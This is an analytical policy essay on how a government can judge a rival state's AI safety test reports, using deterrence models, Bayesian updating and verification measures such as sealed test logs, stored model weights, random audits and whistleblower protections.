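The penalty of v/r depends on the rival's threat never to believe the state again. Carrying out that threat also hurts the rival, which loses information it could have used. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare the threat to a parent's warning to a child that nobody believes a liar. After the child lies, both would rather forget the warning and start again, so the warning does little to deter a child who knows this.

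Kivinen and Kuzmics look for agreements that the two sides would not want to renegotiate in this way. Under their weak test, an agreement fails if it ever leads to a situation that both sides like less than another situation the same agreement allows. Their main result is that no agreement that passes gives the listener anything close to its best outcome, in which the adviser is truthful and the listener uses the information entirely for its own benefit. Agreements that pass usually involve a compromise.

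For example, suppose the ministry reports truthfully on ten AI models, six of them safe. The rival accepts the six safe models and rejects the four dangerous ones, so all ten of its decisions are correct. To punish a lie, the rival would have to reject some safe models. It would then make fewer correct decisions, so it would prefer to call off the punishment.

Now suppose the rival normally also accepts two of the four dangerous models, perhaps under protest. It makes eight correct decisions, and the ministry gets eight models accepted. After a lie, the rival rejects all the dangerous models and one safe one for a while. It now makes nine correct decisions, so it doesn't want to end the punishment early, but the ministry gets only five models accepted. The threat is credible because the rival had been accepting two dangerous models as a concession and can start rejecting them.

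A rival that wants honest reports of bad results has to tolerate some of them, because the ministry gains nothing from admitting anything if every admission brings the harshest response available. Kivinen and Kuzmics also describe a compromise in which the adviser exaggerates and the listener knows it but acts as if it believed every word.

The model leaves out some difficulties that two governments would face. Each round is a new problem unrelated to the last, whereas version 5 of an AI system builds on version 4.1. Both sides also learn the truth at the end of every round. Kivinen and Kuzmics admit that their main assumption about what the players can observe is probably too strong. They argue that a weaker version would do, but it still requires the truth to come out. If exposure takes years, the officials who made the threat may have left, and their successors will have even less reason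 to carry it out.

Disbelief may simply wear off too. In *The Might of the Pen*, a state caught bluffing has trouble communicating only in the near future. If the rival starts to believe the state again T years after exposure, the penalty falls from v/r to

L = v(1 − e^(−rT))/r.

The next table gives the largest gain from lying that this penalty can outweigh at λ = 0.1, again in years of belief.

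| Belief returns after | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.3 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 5 years | 2.9 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 10 years | 5.2 | 3.2 | 0.79 |
| never | 13.3 | 5 | 0.83 |

A rival that forgives after five years loses most of its power to deter the patient state from lying, but little of its power to deter the impatient one, which gives little weight to later years anyway. However, forgiveness also gives a state that is no longer believed a reason to tell the truth, because it can win back belief in five years. If the rival would never believe it again, it would have no such reason, since it would have no reputation left to protect.

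### When one side expects a decisive lead

Reputation matters to a state only as long as it still needs its rival to believe it. Some people expect powerful AI to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against every other country and keep that position. That country could largely ignore what others thought of its reports. If a state's leaders put the chance of this at h per year, h is added to the discount rate r. Suppose λ = 0.1 and r would otherwise be 0.05. With no prospect of a decisive advantage, losing its rival's belief outweighs a gain worth up to 13.3 years of being believed. A 5% chance per year cuts this limit to 5 years, and a 25% chance cuts it to 0.83 years.

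The effect is stronger still if the leaders think they know when they will stop needing the rival to believe them. If they are sure it will be in ten years, the penalty outweighs a gain of at most 2.7 years of belief. If they are sure it will be in three years, the penalty outweighs a gain of only about four and a half months. Similarly, in the last period of Morris's model, a biased adviser no longer has a reason to protect his reputation and always gives the biased advice.

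In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to stake its reputation on a public promise. But an aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. States hold each other to account by dealing with each other repeatedly, so a bad reputation abroad could do negligible harm to a state that no longer needed the international system. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its promise, because ruling as a tyrant is less attractive than prospering alongside others, but that this reason would probably be too weak to make the promise credible.

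They call this the power shift problem, and it applies just as much to safety reports. They also describe a type shift problem, where a government with good intentions today may have different leaders or aims once it has the power. That matters less for a test report than for a promise, because a later change of government can't alter whether the model took over the simulated grid 12 times in August.

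An expensive gesture does not solve the power shift problem either. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from calming its rivals, so it would be willing to pay for the same gesture. A state that builds a costly testing institute has therefore not shown that it will report the institute's results truthfully. Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements where the state hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word. Such a deposit would give the state something to lose even if it no longer cared what its rival believed. But the deposit would have to be large compared with the value of a decisive lead, and governments have little experience with anything like it.

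Patell and Guest stress that it is far from clear whether a decisive advantage is possible. But an analyst judging a report needs to know whether the sender's leaders expect one, because leaders who wrongly believe they are three years from dominance have as little reason to protect their reputation as leaders who are right. Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage would require AI both to bring a sudden leap in military capability and to undermine nuclear deterrence. If progress is gradual, other states can keep up, and the leading state will still need them to believe what it says. An analyst can look at the leaders' speeches, their budgets and the secrecy around their largest projects for signs of whether they expect a decisive advantage.

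Katzke and Futerman also argue that both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race for superintelligence, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. On that view, a rival's belief is worth a great deal because it prevents a race that both sides fear. But the gain from a successful lie is also larger, and reputation can offset only so much of it. Even if exposure were immediate and certain, the penalty could not exceed v/r, which is 20 years' worth of belief for a state with r = 0.05. If its leaders think a decisive lead is worth more than that, reputation alone will not keep them honest about the model that could bring it, whatever the exposure rate. Katzke and Futerman therefore want states to verify each other's compliance instead of relying on trust.

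## Working out how far to believe a report: an example with numbers

Most reports concern something smaller than a decisive lead in AI, so the fear of exposure can affect whether the sender lies. Suppose a ministry writes to a rival government about a new commercial model: "In October 2026, testers gave the model 100 attempts at the grid-takeover test. It succeeded in 2. The danger threshold was 5." This claim is precise enough for later evidence to contradict. The model's developer will sell access to it but keep its weights secret. An analyst in the rival government must estimate how likely the model is to be safe, which here means that an honest, competent test would put it below the threshold.

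### From the starting belief to the belief after the report

Before reading the report, the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is safe. This prior should come from evidence the ministry didn't supply, such as how similar foreign models behave and how the company's earlier products turned out.

As before, a "passed" report multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1/q, where q is the lying rate. Here the odds start at 7:3.

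Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how CIA analysts tested this method. A machine stored the current odds, and the analysts judged only how much more likely each new piece of evidence was under one hypothesis than under the other. When evidence is hard to judge this way, Zlotnick has the analyst imagine even odds beforehand and ask what the odds would be afterwards. An analyst can use the same question for a safety report. If the report would move the analyst from even odds to two to one, the analyst has in effect set q at 0.5.

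The analyst can estimate q a little better than by intuition, because a state with bad results lies if the gain exceeds the expected loss from exposure. The analyst guesses that the gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 years' worth of being believed. With an exposure rate of λ = 0.1, and if the state's discount rate is r = 0.1, the prospect of losing its rival's belief deters lies worth up to 5 years, as calculated earlier. Half of the possible gains are larger than that, so q is 0.5. The odds that the model is safe double from 7:3 to 14:3, which raises the analyst's belief that it is safe from 70% to 82%.

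If r is 0.3, the same prospect deters only lies worth up to 0.83 years. The lying rate is then 0.92, and the analyst's belief reaches 72%, barely higher than it was before the report.

These figures also assume that the tests never miss a dangerous model. If honest testers miss one in ten, the ministry will report "passed" for 55% of dangerous models instead of 50%, and belief rises to 81% instead of 82%. The difference is small because, in this example, lying hides many more dangerous models than testing error does. Testing error would matter more for a state that rarely lied.

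### When doubt makes lying less attractive

The 82% figure is based on the assumption that a liar gets the full gain. But a rival that is only 82% convinced will probably keep some precautions, such as extra protection for its own power grid, which would reduce the liar's gain.

Suppose the gain is proportional to the rival's belief. A lie that would be worth 6 years if the rival fully believed it brings only 4.9 years at 82%, which is less than the 5 it costs. The state no longer tells that lie. Working this through for every possible gain lowers the lying rate to 0.39, which makes the report more believable, at 86%. But at 86% the gains are bigger again, and some lies become worthwhile after all. The two quantities settle when both of these hold:

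q = 1 − 5/(10 × belief), and belief = 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3q).

The solution is a lying rate of q = 0.41 and a belief of 85%. For the impatient state, with r = 0.3, the lying rate settles at 0.89 and belief at 72.5%, so the feedback hardly helps.

It may not help with the more patient state either. The calculation reduces the gain from this lie but not the value of being believed in later years. If the rival will be just as doubtful about future reports, the state also has less to lose. If the gain and the possible loss shrink by the same proportion, q returns to 0.5 and belief to 82%, so the three extra points are not secure.

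### Whether that is enough to act on

How much belief the rival needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) reviews a rule that doctors can use to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. By the same rule, if trusting a dangerous model is C times as bad as distrusting a safe one, the rival should accept the model only if its belief that the model is safe is at least C/(C + 1). If C is 9, it needs 90%. At exactly 90%, accepting has a 10% chance of a loss of 9 and rejecting has a 90% chance of a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.9 either way.

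None of the beliefs so far reaches 90%. At 85%, the rival should ask for more evidence or object to the launch. It could also accept a launch to a limited number of users, which would reduce the harm if the model is dangerous. If that lowers C to 5, the rival needs to be only 83% sure.

Few governments could say whether C is 5 or 9. Nixon and colleagues therefore suggest working backwards from the probability to the value of C at which the decision would change. Their example is a patient with a 6% chance of developing a urinary infection with symptoms. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat would be at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly, and a doctor can often judge that without putting a number on either harm. For the AI model, the limit on C is the odds that it is safe. If the model is 85% likely to be safe, accepting it makes sense when misplaced trust is less than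 5.7 times as bad as misplaced distrust. With the impatient state's report, the limit is about 2.6, compared with 2.3 if the ministry had sent nothing.

A strict threshold also changes the state's incentives. Suppose the rival either accepts or rejects a launch, and the state gains nothing from a lie if the launch is rejected. If the rival accepted every "passed" report from the state with r = 0.1, q would be 0.5 and belief would be only 82%, below the 90% threshold, so the rival would do better to reject them. If it rejected every report, the state would gain nothing by lying, and its reports would deserve more trust. In the stable outcome, the rival accepts about two thirds of the reports and the state lies less often, with q at about 0.26, which puts belief at exactly 90%. On average, the rival then does no better than if it rejected every launch.

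### What five quiet years add

Now suppose five years pass and nobody produces evidence against the report. At λ = 0.1, a false report had a chance of e^(−0.5), or 61%, of going unexposed that long, while a true report had nothing to expose. The absence of contrary evidence therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1/e^(−0.5), or 1.65.

The formula that Min and Ederer use for a message that nobody has flagged as a lie combines both steps. It multiplies the lying rate by the chance that a lie escapes detection:

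belief = p/(p + (1 − p) × q × e^(−λt)).

Without the feedback, belief rises from 82% to 88% for the state with r = 0.1, and from 72% to 81% for the one with r = 0.3. With the feedback, it rises from 85% to 90%, just enough to accept the model if C is 9. By then, five years have passed since the launch. The rival can use the silence to decide whether to keep tolerating the model or how to treat the ministry's next report, but it comes too late for the original decision.

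*Balanced Social Learning* (2026) contains a general version of this pattern. When bad news can arrive only about a bad option, each quiet period multiplies the odds that the option is good by the same factor. At λ = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11 per year. The gain in percentage points shrinks as belief approaches 100%.

The exposure rate used to interpret silence can differ from the one that deters lying. A spy the sender doesn't know about has no effect on q, but the spy's failure to find anything is still evidence. If the spy would have had a 50% chance of uncovering a lie within five years, finding nothing in that time doubles the odds that the report is true again, from 88% to 94% in probability. An analyst who wouldn't be told what the spy found can't count this silence as evidence. The years after the company withdraws the model also count for little, because accidents and outside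 tests can no longer expose a lie.

False alarms also make silence weaker evidence that a report is true. If a true report has a 3% chance per year of attracting apparent evidence of lying, five years without any such evidence multiply the odds that the report is true by 1.42 instead of 1.65, and belief reaches 87%.

A bigger problem arises if the states that lie are also the ones that keep secrets well. In the earlier example, a state was equally likely to be leaky, with an exposure rate of 19%, or secretive, with a rate of 1%. If only the secretive kind lies about bad results, q is still 0.5, but five quiet years now multiply the odds by just 1.05, which raises belief from 82% to 83%. Zlotnick calls this kind of problem nonindependence, meaning that the value of one piece of evidence depends on the evidence that came before it.

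The report also becomes weaker evidence as time passes. Zlotnick gives the example of Soviet leaders who assured the public in 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them would have had to allow for a later change of policy. Similarly, the company can retrain the model after a test in October 2026, and five quiet years are weak evidence about a version that is two months old.

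### Which input matters most

The table gives the belief in a report when it arrives, before any silence and without the feedback. For a patient state with r = 0.05, the calculation sometimes gives a lying rate of zero, because the penalty exceeds the largest gain the analyst allowed for. No analyst should be that sure about the largest possible gain, so the table uses a minimum q of 0.1.

| Exposure rate λ | Discount rate r | Lying rate q | Belief from a 50% prior | Belief from a 70% prior | Belief from a 90% prior |
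|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.017 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 54% | 73% | 91% |
| 0.017 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 67% | 82% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 52% | 72% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 55% | 74% | 92% |

The prior has the largest effect on the final belief. With λ and r both at 0.1, raising the prior from 50% to 90% raises the final belief from 67% to 95%, but most of that difference reflects what the analyst already believed. The discount rate, r, has the largest effect on how much the report should change the analyst's belief. With a 70% prior and λ at 0.1, the final belief is 96% if r is 0.05 and 72% if r is 0.3. With the same prior and r at 0.1, raising λ almost eighteenfold, from 0.017 to 0.3, raises the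 final belief only from 73% to 90%.

A high discount rate also shrinks the penalty, so against the state with r = 0.3, even immediate and certain exposure would deter only lies worth up to 3.3 years. The lying rate would still be 0.67, and belief would be 78%. An analyst with a week to study this report would probably learn more by examining how long the government expects to need its rival's trust than by refining the estimate of the exposure rate.

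The table leaves out the range of possible gains, which matters about as much as the values it includes. With λ and r at 0.1, a range of 0 to 20 years gives a belief of 76%, and a range of 0 to 6 years gives 93%. Analysts seldom have good evidence for any particular range, so they should try several and report the spread of results.

Results like these look more exact than they are. CIA's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, written by analysts who had applied the method to three problems, acknowledges many limitations. It found the results least satisfying for the Middle East, the most complex of the three. Zlotnick answers the charge of false precision by arguing that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but the disagreement is harder to see. That seems a good reason to write down q, λ and r even when they are guesses.

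### Common mistakes

One mistake is to use the chance that a lie ever comes out instead of the chance that it comes out in time. At λ = 0.1, only 39% of lies come out within five years, and it takes 23 years to reach 90%. For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites a target of about 90% for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded in its book on arms control verification that the only workable standard was detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Someone who writes "these things always come out" without giving a date has usually made this mistake. With r = 0.1, treating exposure as certain and immediate would lower the calculated lying rate from 0.5 to zero.

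Another mistake is to treat silence as proof. An analyst may be making it if they become nearly certain after a quiet year or two, or can't say who would have found the evidence and how. If the prior is 50% and the report itself deserves no weight, five quiet years at λ = 0.1 raise the probability that the report is true to only 62%. Some analysts make the opposite mistake and take silence as a sign of a skilful cover-up. Silence is at least as likely after a true report as after a false one, so it can't count against the report.

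Analysts also assume penalties that nobody would impose. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection alone may not deter a violator. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, revisits Iklé's further point that a violator is no worse off than before if the response only restores the earlier military balance. A stronger response requires the injured country to accept higher defence spending and the risk of a fiercer arms race. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* gives the example of North Korea, where inspectors exposed violations and made a global response legitimate but could not by themselves stop the country from leaving the treaty or developing weapons.

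This mistake is easy to spot when an assessment includes a penalty without saying who would impose it and what they would lose by doing so. Suppose the analyst adds sanctions to the state's expected loss, and they would hurt the state as much as losing 10 years of belief. With λ and r at 0.1, the calculated lying rate, q, falls to zero. If there is only a 20% chance that the rival would impose the sanctions, q is 0.4 and belief is 85%. Even the original 82% is based on the assumption that the rival would never believe the state again. If belief would return after five years, the report should raise the analyst's belief only from 70% to 74%.

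The hardest mistake to notice in one's own work is letting the prior influence q. Zlotnick points out that an analyst who found it hard to believe the Soviet Union would send missiles to Cuba would also have doubted the refugees who said they had seen them. An analyst who already thinks a model is safe may judge the ministry honest for that reason, and so count the same opinion twice. The sign of this mistake is that the estimated lying rate changes when the analyst's view of the model changes, although nothing new has emerged about the ministry. Governments do this too. According to SIPRI, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations gave the SALT arms control agreements excellent compliance reports, and the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

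## Making later exposure more likely

An analyst cannot change the exposure rate λ, the penalty L or the discount rate r, but two governments can agree to change them. Rivals that distrust each other could adopt the measures below without opening their laboratories when the report is issued.

| Measure | What it changes | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing the test logs | Raises λ, reduces false alarms | The reporting state can seal them alone, but both states must agree when to open them |
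| Storing the model's weights for a retest | Raises λ | Both states and the developer |
| Auditing a random share of old reports | Raises λ | Both states |
| A whistleblower programme | Raises λ, may add false alarms | Both states, or only one if it just offers asylum and money |
| Leniency for corrections | Lowers L for states that correct a report in time | The recipient, which must announce it in advance |
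| A panel that examines intelligence | Raises the expected L, reduces false alarms | Both states and the panel's members |

Shih and colleagues divide methods of verifying AI commitments into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, and note that some mechanisms are more mature than others. Most of the measures in the table are forms of oversight that a government could start with existing technology.

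### Sealing the test logs

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters however long the file is. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. A ministry can therefore publish the hash of a test log now and show years later that it hasn't altered the log since.

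For the grid-takeover test, this could work as follows:

1. Before testing starts, the ministry publishes the hash of the test plan, which sets the number of attempts and the danger threshold.
2. At the end of each day of testing, it publishes the hash of that day's logs.
3. Its report to the rival lists all the hashes and the date on which it will hand over the files.
4. On that date, the rival recalculates the hashes from the files and counts the successes itself.

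The ministry needs to add a long random number to the files before hashing them. A test of 100 attempts has only 101 possible scores, so if the ministry hashed nothing but the score, the rival could hash all 101 and see which one matched. Hashing each attempt separately and then hashing the list of hashes would also let the ministry reveal one attempt without the others. That would be useful for a pathogen test, where some of the model's answers may be dangerous for decades.

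This gives an honest ministry some protection against false alarms. If someone circulates a forged log with 12 successes, the ministry can clear itself by opening the real log early.

A dishonest ministry would seal a forged log. The seal would even help it, because a genuine leaked log wouldn't match the published hash and the ministry could call it a fake. But sealing makes the ministry do all its forging at once, before it knows what evidence may come out later. Iraq, by contrast, could adjust its account of its weapons for four years as the inspectors learned more.

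Some proposals would leave less time for forgery. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates recording the evidence from evaluating it. Taps record activity on a data centre's network, the operator commits to those records, and checkers later draw random samples from them. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a design in which a computer owned by the rival hashes every output file as it leaves the building. If a ministry changed 12 successes to 2 that evening, the file would no longer match its hash. But this design is at an early stage, and it puts the rival's equipment at the data centre. The ministry could also run the real test somewhere else and stage a harmless one for the record.

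### Storing the weights for a retest

Forging a log is much riskier if the rival will eventually run the same model. To make that possible, the developer would store the weights of version 4.1 with the prompts, the tools and the simulated grid, and publish a hash of everything. The encrypted drives could stay in a vault in the developer's own country, with both governments' seals on the door. Storage costs almost nothing. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which holds a trillion parameters at two bytes each.

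On the agreed date, officials from both sides would load the model onto a computer that both have inspected, repeat the test and take only the result out of the room. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using protected areas on some AI chips instead. These could run only code that both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other, and could confirm that the evaluated model is the one in use. The paper warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, so a guarded room is probably the better choice for now.

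The retest can be very exact. A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, partly because the software makes random choices and partly because rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles to an exact repeat and think fairly simple methods can remove them all, such as recording the seeds (the starting values for the random choices) and calculating in whole numbers. Repeating attempt 37 should then produce the logged answer letter for letter.

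A ministry that wants to report 98 failures would therefore need 98 real ones, but it can easily get them by running extra attempts and discarding most of the successes. If the true success rate is 12%, about 111 attempts will contain 98 failures. The rival can prevent this by supplying the seeds itself, after the ministry has published the hashes of the weights and the test plan. The ministry then can't choose which attempts to log.

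A ministry could still put a tamer model in the vault. For a commercial model, the rival can save answers from the public interface and check that the stored weights reproduce them. The rival has no such answers for a military model that outsiders have never used, so the retest is weakest for military models, whose reports most need it. The ministry could also claim that a fire destroyed the drives. The two governments should agree beforehand that missing weights count as a failed retest, which gives an honest ministry a reason to keep a second copy.

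Retests can also produce false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 2% will succeed more than 5 times in 100 attempts about 1.5% of the time. The risk is much greater if the testers use better tools than the original ones, so the stored package should include the original tools.

### Choosing the opening date

Suppose the logs and the retest together would expose a lie with probability D when the vault opens after T years. The expected penalty becomes

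L × (w + (1 − w) × D × e^(−(λ + r)T)),

where w = λ/(λ + r) covers the other ways the lie could come out. The table gives the penalty needed to deter a false report about the military model (λ = 0.017), as a multiple of the gain, if D is 80%. That figure is invented, and generous for a model that outsiders have never seen.

| Opening after | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.7 |
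| 3 years | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 10 years | 1.8 | 12 |
| never | 3.9 | about 18 |

A patient state cares little about when a false report would be exposed, so its rival can wait until the model's secrets have lost their value. If the state is impatient, most of the benefit of exposure is gone after ten years.

These measures don't make leaders more patient, but r also includes the chance that the relationship ends before the penalty comes. If a third country holds copies of the encrypted files and the keys, with instructions to open them even if the dialogue has collapsed, a lying state can no longer count on a collapse to prevent exposure. If half of an r of 0.3 came from the chance of the relationship ending, and the whole penalty survived the end of the dialogue, the multiple for an opening after five years would fall from 4.8 to 2.4. In practice only part of the penalty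 would survive, such as lost sales to third countries. The reporting state would also have to trust the third country with its model.

### Auditing two reports in twenty

Opening every vault would be expensive and reveal a lot, so the two governments could instead audit a random share of old reports. For example, if a ministry has sent twenty reports over four years, each with sealed logs and stored weights, the agreement might provide for auditing two of them.

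The two governments can make the draw together, since neither would trust the other to do it alone. Each government writes down a large secret number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, each reveals its number. There are 190 ways to choose two reports from twenty, so they add the numbers, divide by 190 and use the remainder to choose which pair to open. Neither can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. A government that refuses to reveal its number should count as having failed the audit, since it may have calculated the result and disliked it.

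The draw must not depend on the reports' own hashes, because the ministry could add spaces to a false report until its new hash kept it from being selected. Baker and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a developer makes tiny changes to its data until the selection it wants looks like a random sample.

A single false report has only a 10% chance of being one of the two. The chance that the draw includes at least one lie rises with the number of lies:

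| False reports among the twenty | Chance that the draw includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 8 | 65% |

How much this deters lying depends on what follows a bad result. Suppose eight of the twenty models had bad results, each lie gains the state 1, and exposure brings a single penalty of 3. The state then does best to lie about all eight, because it gains 8 and loses only about 2 on average.

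Now suppose a false report in the draw leads the rival to audit the other eighteen, and every lie it finds brings a penalty of 3. If the state lies about all eight, its expected penalty is now almost 16, for the same gain of 8. It does best to lie about only two, for a gain of 2 and an expected penalty of about 1.2. Two audits with this rule would therefore prevent six of the eight lies, if the rival really carried out the extra audits. The state would presumably save the two remaining lies for the models it most wants accepted, so the draw should be more likely to select reports on high-stakes models.

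An audit can also end without a clear answer. Baker and colleagues recommend closer investigation in such cases, and that investigation could include drawing two more reports.

### A safe way for insiders to talk

Insiders rarely expose a secret that only twenty people share. A formal programme could raise each person's chance of talking. Baker and colleagues propose that the state regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the rival has secured, because ordinary secure messaging won't protect an engineer whose office has cameras and whose computer the employer may have tampered with. Everyone goes and stays equally long, so a visit doesn't show who talked.

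Inside, the engineer can read the ministry's report on a computer, with representatives of both sides in the room but unable to see the screen. An engineer who remembers 12 successes would learn that the ministry reported 2. The two governments agree in advance that employees may disclose information such as the nature of the violation and where to look for evidence, but not the weights or the code. If the ministry sends impostors in place of the real testers, each impostor is another person who could reveal the trick.

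Rewards and asylum can also encourage whistleblowers to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* takes as its model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Since nobody collects fines from a lying state, the governments would have to pay rewards from their own fund. To discourage invented accusations, Baker and colleagues would pay only when independent evidence confirms the claim. A sealed log or a retest could provide that evidence. Asylum could extend to the whistleblower's family.

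The effect on λ may be small. The Soviet biological weapons programme implies that each insider has a chance of about 46 in a million per year of exposing the secret. If a programme to encourage exposure raised that chance tenfold for each of the twenty people who know the true grid result, λ for the military model would rise only from 1.7% to 2.5%. The required penalty would fall from 3.9 to 3 times the gain for the patient state and from about 18 to 13 times for the impatient one. If each of the twenty had a 1% chance per year of talking, λ would reach about 20%, and the required penalties would be 1.3 times the gain for the patient state and 2.5 times for the impatient one. But insiders would have to be more than 200 times as likely to talk as they were in the Soviet programme.

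Opinions differ on whether a programme could achieve anything like this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether the incentives could overcome a determined effort to divide up the work and choose loyal staff. Their doubt seems justified for a secret as small as one test result.

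### What whistleblower law protects now

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that the protections for private-sector workers apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. California's SB 53 covers AI safety disclosures, but only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

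Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nothing illegal has happened. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of that bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but Congress was still working on it in early December. A draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would override state AI laws for three years, which could weaken California's protections.

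The European Union already has a general law, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which bans retaliation against workers, contractors and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. Since August 2026, the AI Act has extended the directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The EU's AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so an engineer who tested a military model would get little help from either.

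These laws protect people who report to authorities at home, and in some cases to the public. Neither the American nor the European rules protect someone who takes a secret to a rival government. An American engineer who told Beijing the true result of a grid test would more likely be prosecuted. Domestic protection can still raise λ, because an engineer may tell a regulator or a legislator, and the story may then reach the press.

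Legal protection also has to outweigh what employers can offer for silence. Sayidali and colleagues recall that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but few people would have taken that risk.

### Leniency for states that correct their own reports

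A state that has already lied may want to stop but fear the full penalty. Competition authorities have a similar problem with cartels, and many reduce or cancel the fine for the first member to confess. A recipient of AI safety reports could announce that a state which corrects a false report before any evidence appears will face a reduced penalty.

The reduced penalty for confessing must still exceed the gain from lying, or states would plan to lie and then confess. But it must also be smaller than the loss a state expects from staying silent, or no state would confess. A state that lied did so because it expected to lose less than it gained, so if its circumstances haven't changed since then, no penalty can meet both conditions.

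Leniency is therefore most useful when exposure has just become more likely. Suppose a patient state lied about the military model when λ was 1.7% and the penalty was 3 times the gain. The expected loss was about 0.76 times the gain, so lying made sense. The two governments then agree to audit old reports and protect whistleblowers, which raises λ to 12% and the expected loss to 2.1 times the gain. If the penalty for a state that corrects its own report were reduced to 1.2 times the gain, the state would now choose to correct its old report, and new lies would still be unattractive. Leniency may also appeal to a new government that had no part in the lie.

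Corrections need a deadline, such as the day before an audit draw. Only a full correction should count, since a state might otherwise admit a little at a time, as Iraq did. There should be no penalty for an honest mistake that the ministry reports itself, because an early correction spares both sides a false alarm. The proposed US-China notification system for AI incidents could carry such corrections, if the two governments ever start using it.

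### Showing intelligence to third parties

A government that has stolen the real logs may keep quiet to protect its source. Baker and colleagues say one weakness of national intelligence is that third parties find it hard to verify. Two rivals could agree in advance on a small panel, with one expert from each side and several from countries that both accept.

Suppose a spy reports that attempts 37 and 61 of the grid test succeeded, but the ministry's log records both as failures. The accusing government tells the panel's neutral members this in a secure room and leaves no copies. The members then ask the ministry to open twenty attempts, including those two, and repeat them on the stored weights. The ministry can't tell which of the twenty prompted the request. If attempts 37 and 61 succeed again, the panel can publish that result without mentioning a spy, and if they fail, the panel has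 prevented a false accusation.

In the earlier table of losses, the chances of retaliation and of damage with third parties were both 25%, which gave an expected penalty of 1.5 times the gain. If the panel raised both chances to 50%, the expected penalty would be 2.25 times the gain. That would still be too little to deter a lie about the military model without other measures, but it would be enough to deter a patient state if the logs and weights also became available within ten years.

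The panel could fail in several ways. A member may leak what it sees, and governments that fear this will bring only their weakest intelligence. The accuser also chooses which evidence to show. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the UN Security Council with intelligence about Iraq's weapons, much of which was wrong, so other countries have good reason to ask for a test they can watch. The body that oversees the panel may also deadlock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would begin with an executive council of the United States and China, supported by a technical body that coordinates verification. If the council needed both votes to accept a finding, the accused state could block it.

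A right to inspect adds little to the chance of exposure if nobody uses it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state may not refuse, but no government has ever demanded one.

### Harsher secrecy, treason and audits that come too late

A state may respond by shrinking its teams and watching them more closely, which automation makes easier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, though monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections. Sealed logs and retests don't depend on how many people know the secret, so they remain almost as effective if a team shrinks from twenty people to four.

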